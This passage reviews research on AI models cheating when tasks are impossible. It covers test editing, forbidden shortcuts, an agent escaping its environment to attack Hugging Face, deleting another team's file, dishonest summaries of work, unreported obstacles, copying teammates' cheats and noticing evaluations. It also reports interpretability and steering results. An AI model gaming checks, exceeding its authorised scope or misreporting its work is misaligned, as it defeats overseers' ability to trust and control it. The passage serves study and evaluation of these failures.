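Zhong and colleagues then let models end a run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Scores on the original tasks dropped only a little, so the models were not asking for help on every task. GPT-5 could evidently recognize the fault in most of the tasks where it would otherwise have cheated, but it had lacked an honest way to end the run. Rewards for abstaining give models a similar option during training, whereas this change applied only to the use of finished models.

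Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero but lowered performance on the original tasks. Making them read-only preserved that performance and stopped models from editing them, though models could still write code that special-cased the tests.

Among the software tasks, models cheated more often when the original version of the task was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a cheating model has to understand the code, which takes longer in a complicated project. Honest success was impossible on all of these tasks, so the trend probably reflects how hard it was to cheat. In games and office tasks, where the loopholes stayed about equally easy to use, cheating instead rose with difficulty.

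### A signal that rises before a hack

A model may work honestly for many turns before it cheats, even though the contradictory test is present from the start of the run. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a change inside the model that comes before the cheating, using the open models Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B.

Each model first wrote short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code. The work went well in some stories and badly in others, but none mentioned cheating. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They subtracted the average for the stories where the work went well from the average for those where it went badly, and called the resulting direction "task badness". They could then measure how far the model's activations pointed in that direction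 at each moment of a run.

As a check, the researchers told each model how many times its fix had failed and how many seconds the tests had taken. The signal rose with the number of failures and levelled off after about ten, but it did not rise comparably with the number of seconds.

The main comparison used Qwen on ImpossibleBench, with 48 runs that cheated, 48 that failed honestly and 20 on a solvable version. The signal's size is a percentage of the activation vector's length. In the cheating runs, it rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file. In the honest failures, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the same period. After the edit, the signal in the cheating runs peaked at 6.5%, then fell to 0.8% by the end, close to the level in the solvable runs, while the honest failures ended at 5.6%.

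The cheating runs and honest failures both faced an impossible task, so the ceiling cannot explain why some runs cheated and others didn't. The signal's level doesn't fully explain it either, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the other runs cheated. The signal's rise within a run was more informative. A randomly chosen cheating run had a larger rise than a randomly chosen honest one 77% of the time.

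Besides having higher attainable quality, the solvable runs involve fewer failures than the impossible ones and often end sooner. Four of the 20 had finished before the turn the researchers used for comparison. The signal is low in these runs, as we would expect if it tracks repeated failure, whether or not the model knows that success is impossible.

### The same signal on solvable tasks

The researchers also tested programming problems that could be solved honestly, adding a forbidden function that returned the answer. Qwen's signal again rose before it cheated, but this result is based on five cheating runs, all on one problem. The comparison groups were 19 failed runs and 15 solved ones.

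GPT-OSS cheated in 14 runs, failed honestly in 40 and solved the problem in 46. Its signal was higher in the cheating runs than in the solved ones, but about as high in the honest failures as in the cheating runs. Gemma solved all 38 of the hardest problems the researchers tried, so it did not need the forbidden function.

Gemma's second test used a business-writing task from CheatBench in which a reviewer never accepts the work. The signal separated cheating runs from honest ones only at the moment of cheating. Most cheating runs opened a competitor's finished document after one rejection or none. The instructions did not clearly forbid this, so the model may not have classified it as cheating.

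### Changing the signal

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested whether the task-badness signal, which rises before cheating, also causes it. They subtracted the task-badness direction from Qwen's activations while it worked on an impossible task where it normally cheated in 97% of runs. The amount subtracted is a fraction of the activation vector's length. The last column covers runs that did not cheat.

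| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the smallest of these amounts, Qwen still recognized the contradiction and kept trying honest fixes for longer. At the largest, it mostly lost the ability to notice failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed when the output showed it had failed. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would have preferred the most impaired model.

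Adding the direction had the opposite effect, raising cheating from 41% to 87% on a second impossible task. On the first task, subtracting a desperation direction at a strength of 0.25 lowered cheating to 64%, and subtracting an impossibility direction at the same strength lowered it to 80%. A random direction at that strength had no effect. The model's representation that work is going badly may therefore affect cheating more than its representation that the work cannot succeed.

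This is good evidence of a causal effect in Qwen, but the intervention was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural changes in the signal probably explain only part of the cheating. The evidence from the other models was weaker. In Gemma, subtracting the direction lowered cheating on an impossible coding task from 42% to 20% but had no clear effect on the business-writing task. In GPT-OSS, it lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random directions lowered it further, apparently because the model reasoned for longer and solved the problem honestly more often.

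The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning on impossible tasks could strengthen the link between repeated failure and cheating, because cheating earns a reward and ends the failures. They did not train a model to test this. If they are right, the cheating could spread to any task on which a model keeps failing, since the model has information about its failures but not about the best attainable result.

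### Results for models released in 2026

Anthropic tests its models on impossible tasks before release. The rates below come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The computer-use tasks require a model to operate software through its graphical interface. The second figure in each pair is the rate when the prompt discouraged hacking.

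| Model | Impossible coding tasks | Impossible computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0%, 37.5% | 24.0%, 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5%, 20.0% | 13.3%, 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less than Anthropic's earlier models on the coding tasks, continuing the trend that Zhong and colleagues saw among Claude models. It still hacked on one coding task in five when the prompt discouraged hacking. The same kind of prompt seems to have increased hacking by Opus 4.6 on computer-use tasks, although the increase could be noise if the test was small.

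OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe that benchmark as effectively impossible.

OpenAI later built a test modelled on the incident, which gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is the strongest sign so far that a developer can prevent impossible tasks from leading to misconduct. But the test mixes hard and impossible tasks, and OpenAI designed it around a failure it already knew about.

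The improvement also did not carry over to every setting. In the CheatBench chess experiment, GPT-6 Astra cheated in nearly every game under the original prompt. In an earlier version of that experiment, by Palisade Research, o3 never won fairly and hacked the game in 88% of its runs (Ward, 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). A model can therefore have a cheating rate of zero on one test of this kind and a very high rate on another.

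Impossible tasks also arise by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and counted any action outside a task's scope or against its rules as cheating. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news article (茄子, 2026), reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. A configuration error had made one task unsolvable, but a model kept trying to solve it and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. AISI attributes cheating largely to how developers train their models, including alignment training, and not to capability alone.

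### Obstacles that models do not report

A model responds well to an impossible task when it explains what went wrong. It can fail to do this without editing a test or breaking a rule, so the failure may not show up in cheating rates.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. The new models did worse on this measure, but they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks.

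Not mentioning an obstacle is an exploit if a grader then credits the model for work it could not do. OpenAI's result does not show whether such credit during training caused the omissions.

Models can differ greatly in how honestly they describe their work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's.

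### Differences between developers' models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for models from many developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports most of the rates below.

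| Models | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual rates are uncertain. The 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5 probably extends several points either side of its average (Faisal gives 1.2% to 7.8%), but this is small compared with the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios alone cannot explain a gap of nearly eightyfold. Models from the same company also differ widely, as Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models do.

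Training probably explains much of this variation, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the models also differ in size and ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models and cheats least, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more.

Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary, so the low cheating rates are only limited evidence about the hypothesis. A model may cheat in 0.8% of runs because training taught it to accept failure, or because it can do the tasks honestly and rarely fails. Only the first explanation would keep the rate low when honest success is impossible. To distinguish the two, researchers could remove the honest solution from each scenario and leave everything else unchanged. If the rate stayed near 0.8%, training would have removed the link between cheating and the highest quality attainable honestly, at least in those scenarios.

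### The missing rate on solvable tasks

A model's cheating rate on impossible tasks has to be compared with its rate on the solvable originals. If a model cheats on 40% of the impossible tasks and 38% of the originals, it cheats in general, and making the tasks impossible adds almost nothing. If it cheats on only 2% of the originals, the impossibility accounts for most of its cheating on the impossible tasks.

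ImpossibleBench pairs each impossible task with its solvable original, but a pass on an original may be honest, so researchers need another way to detect cheating there. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude models as monitors, which caught 86–89% of known cheats on the impossible competition problems but only 42–65% on the software tasks. The researchers read some of the runs that the monitors had flagged on original tasks, and most were real cheating. The cheating rate on solvable tasks is therefore above zero, but a monitor that misses half the cheats would halve the measured rate. A fairer comparison would apply one measure to both versions, such as whether the model edited a forbidden file.

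Cheating can be common even when every task has a solution. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 solvable cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passing runs. Strict instructions lowered the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they increased it in four models. Some tasks may have been too hard for particular models, since the average honest success rate was only 26.1%.

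A third condition would help separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of repeated rejection. Researchers could give a model a solvable task but have the grader reject the first few submissions regardless of their content. If the model cheated as often as it did on the impossible version, repeated rejection would be enough to explain its behaviour.

Cheating rates also depend on what a model sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate reached 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with no record of earlier attempts, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.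 A low rate for a model working alone may therefore not hold in a team.

Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. Two contradictory tests are an obvious clue, and the code and prompts for ImpossibleBench have been public since 2025. This could lower the rate if the model infers that the test measures honesty, or raise it if the model concludes that nothing real is at stake. OpenAI tracks related reasoning in GPT-6 Astra's system card under the names "metagaming" and "oversight gaming". Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on, but a model can still notice that a scenario is artificial. Accidental faults in ordinary work, like AISI's misconfigured task, would give fewer clues, but researchers would have to find enough of them to measure a rate.
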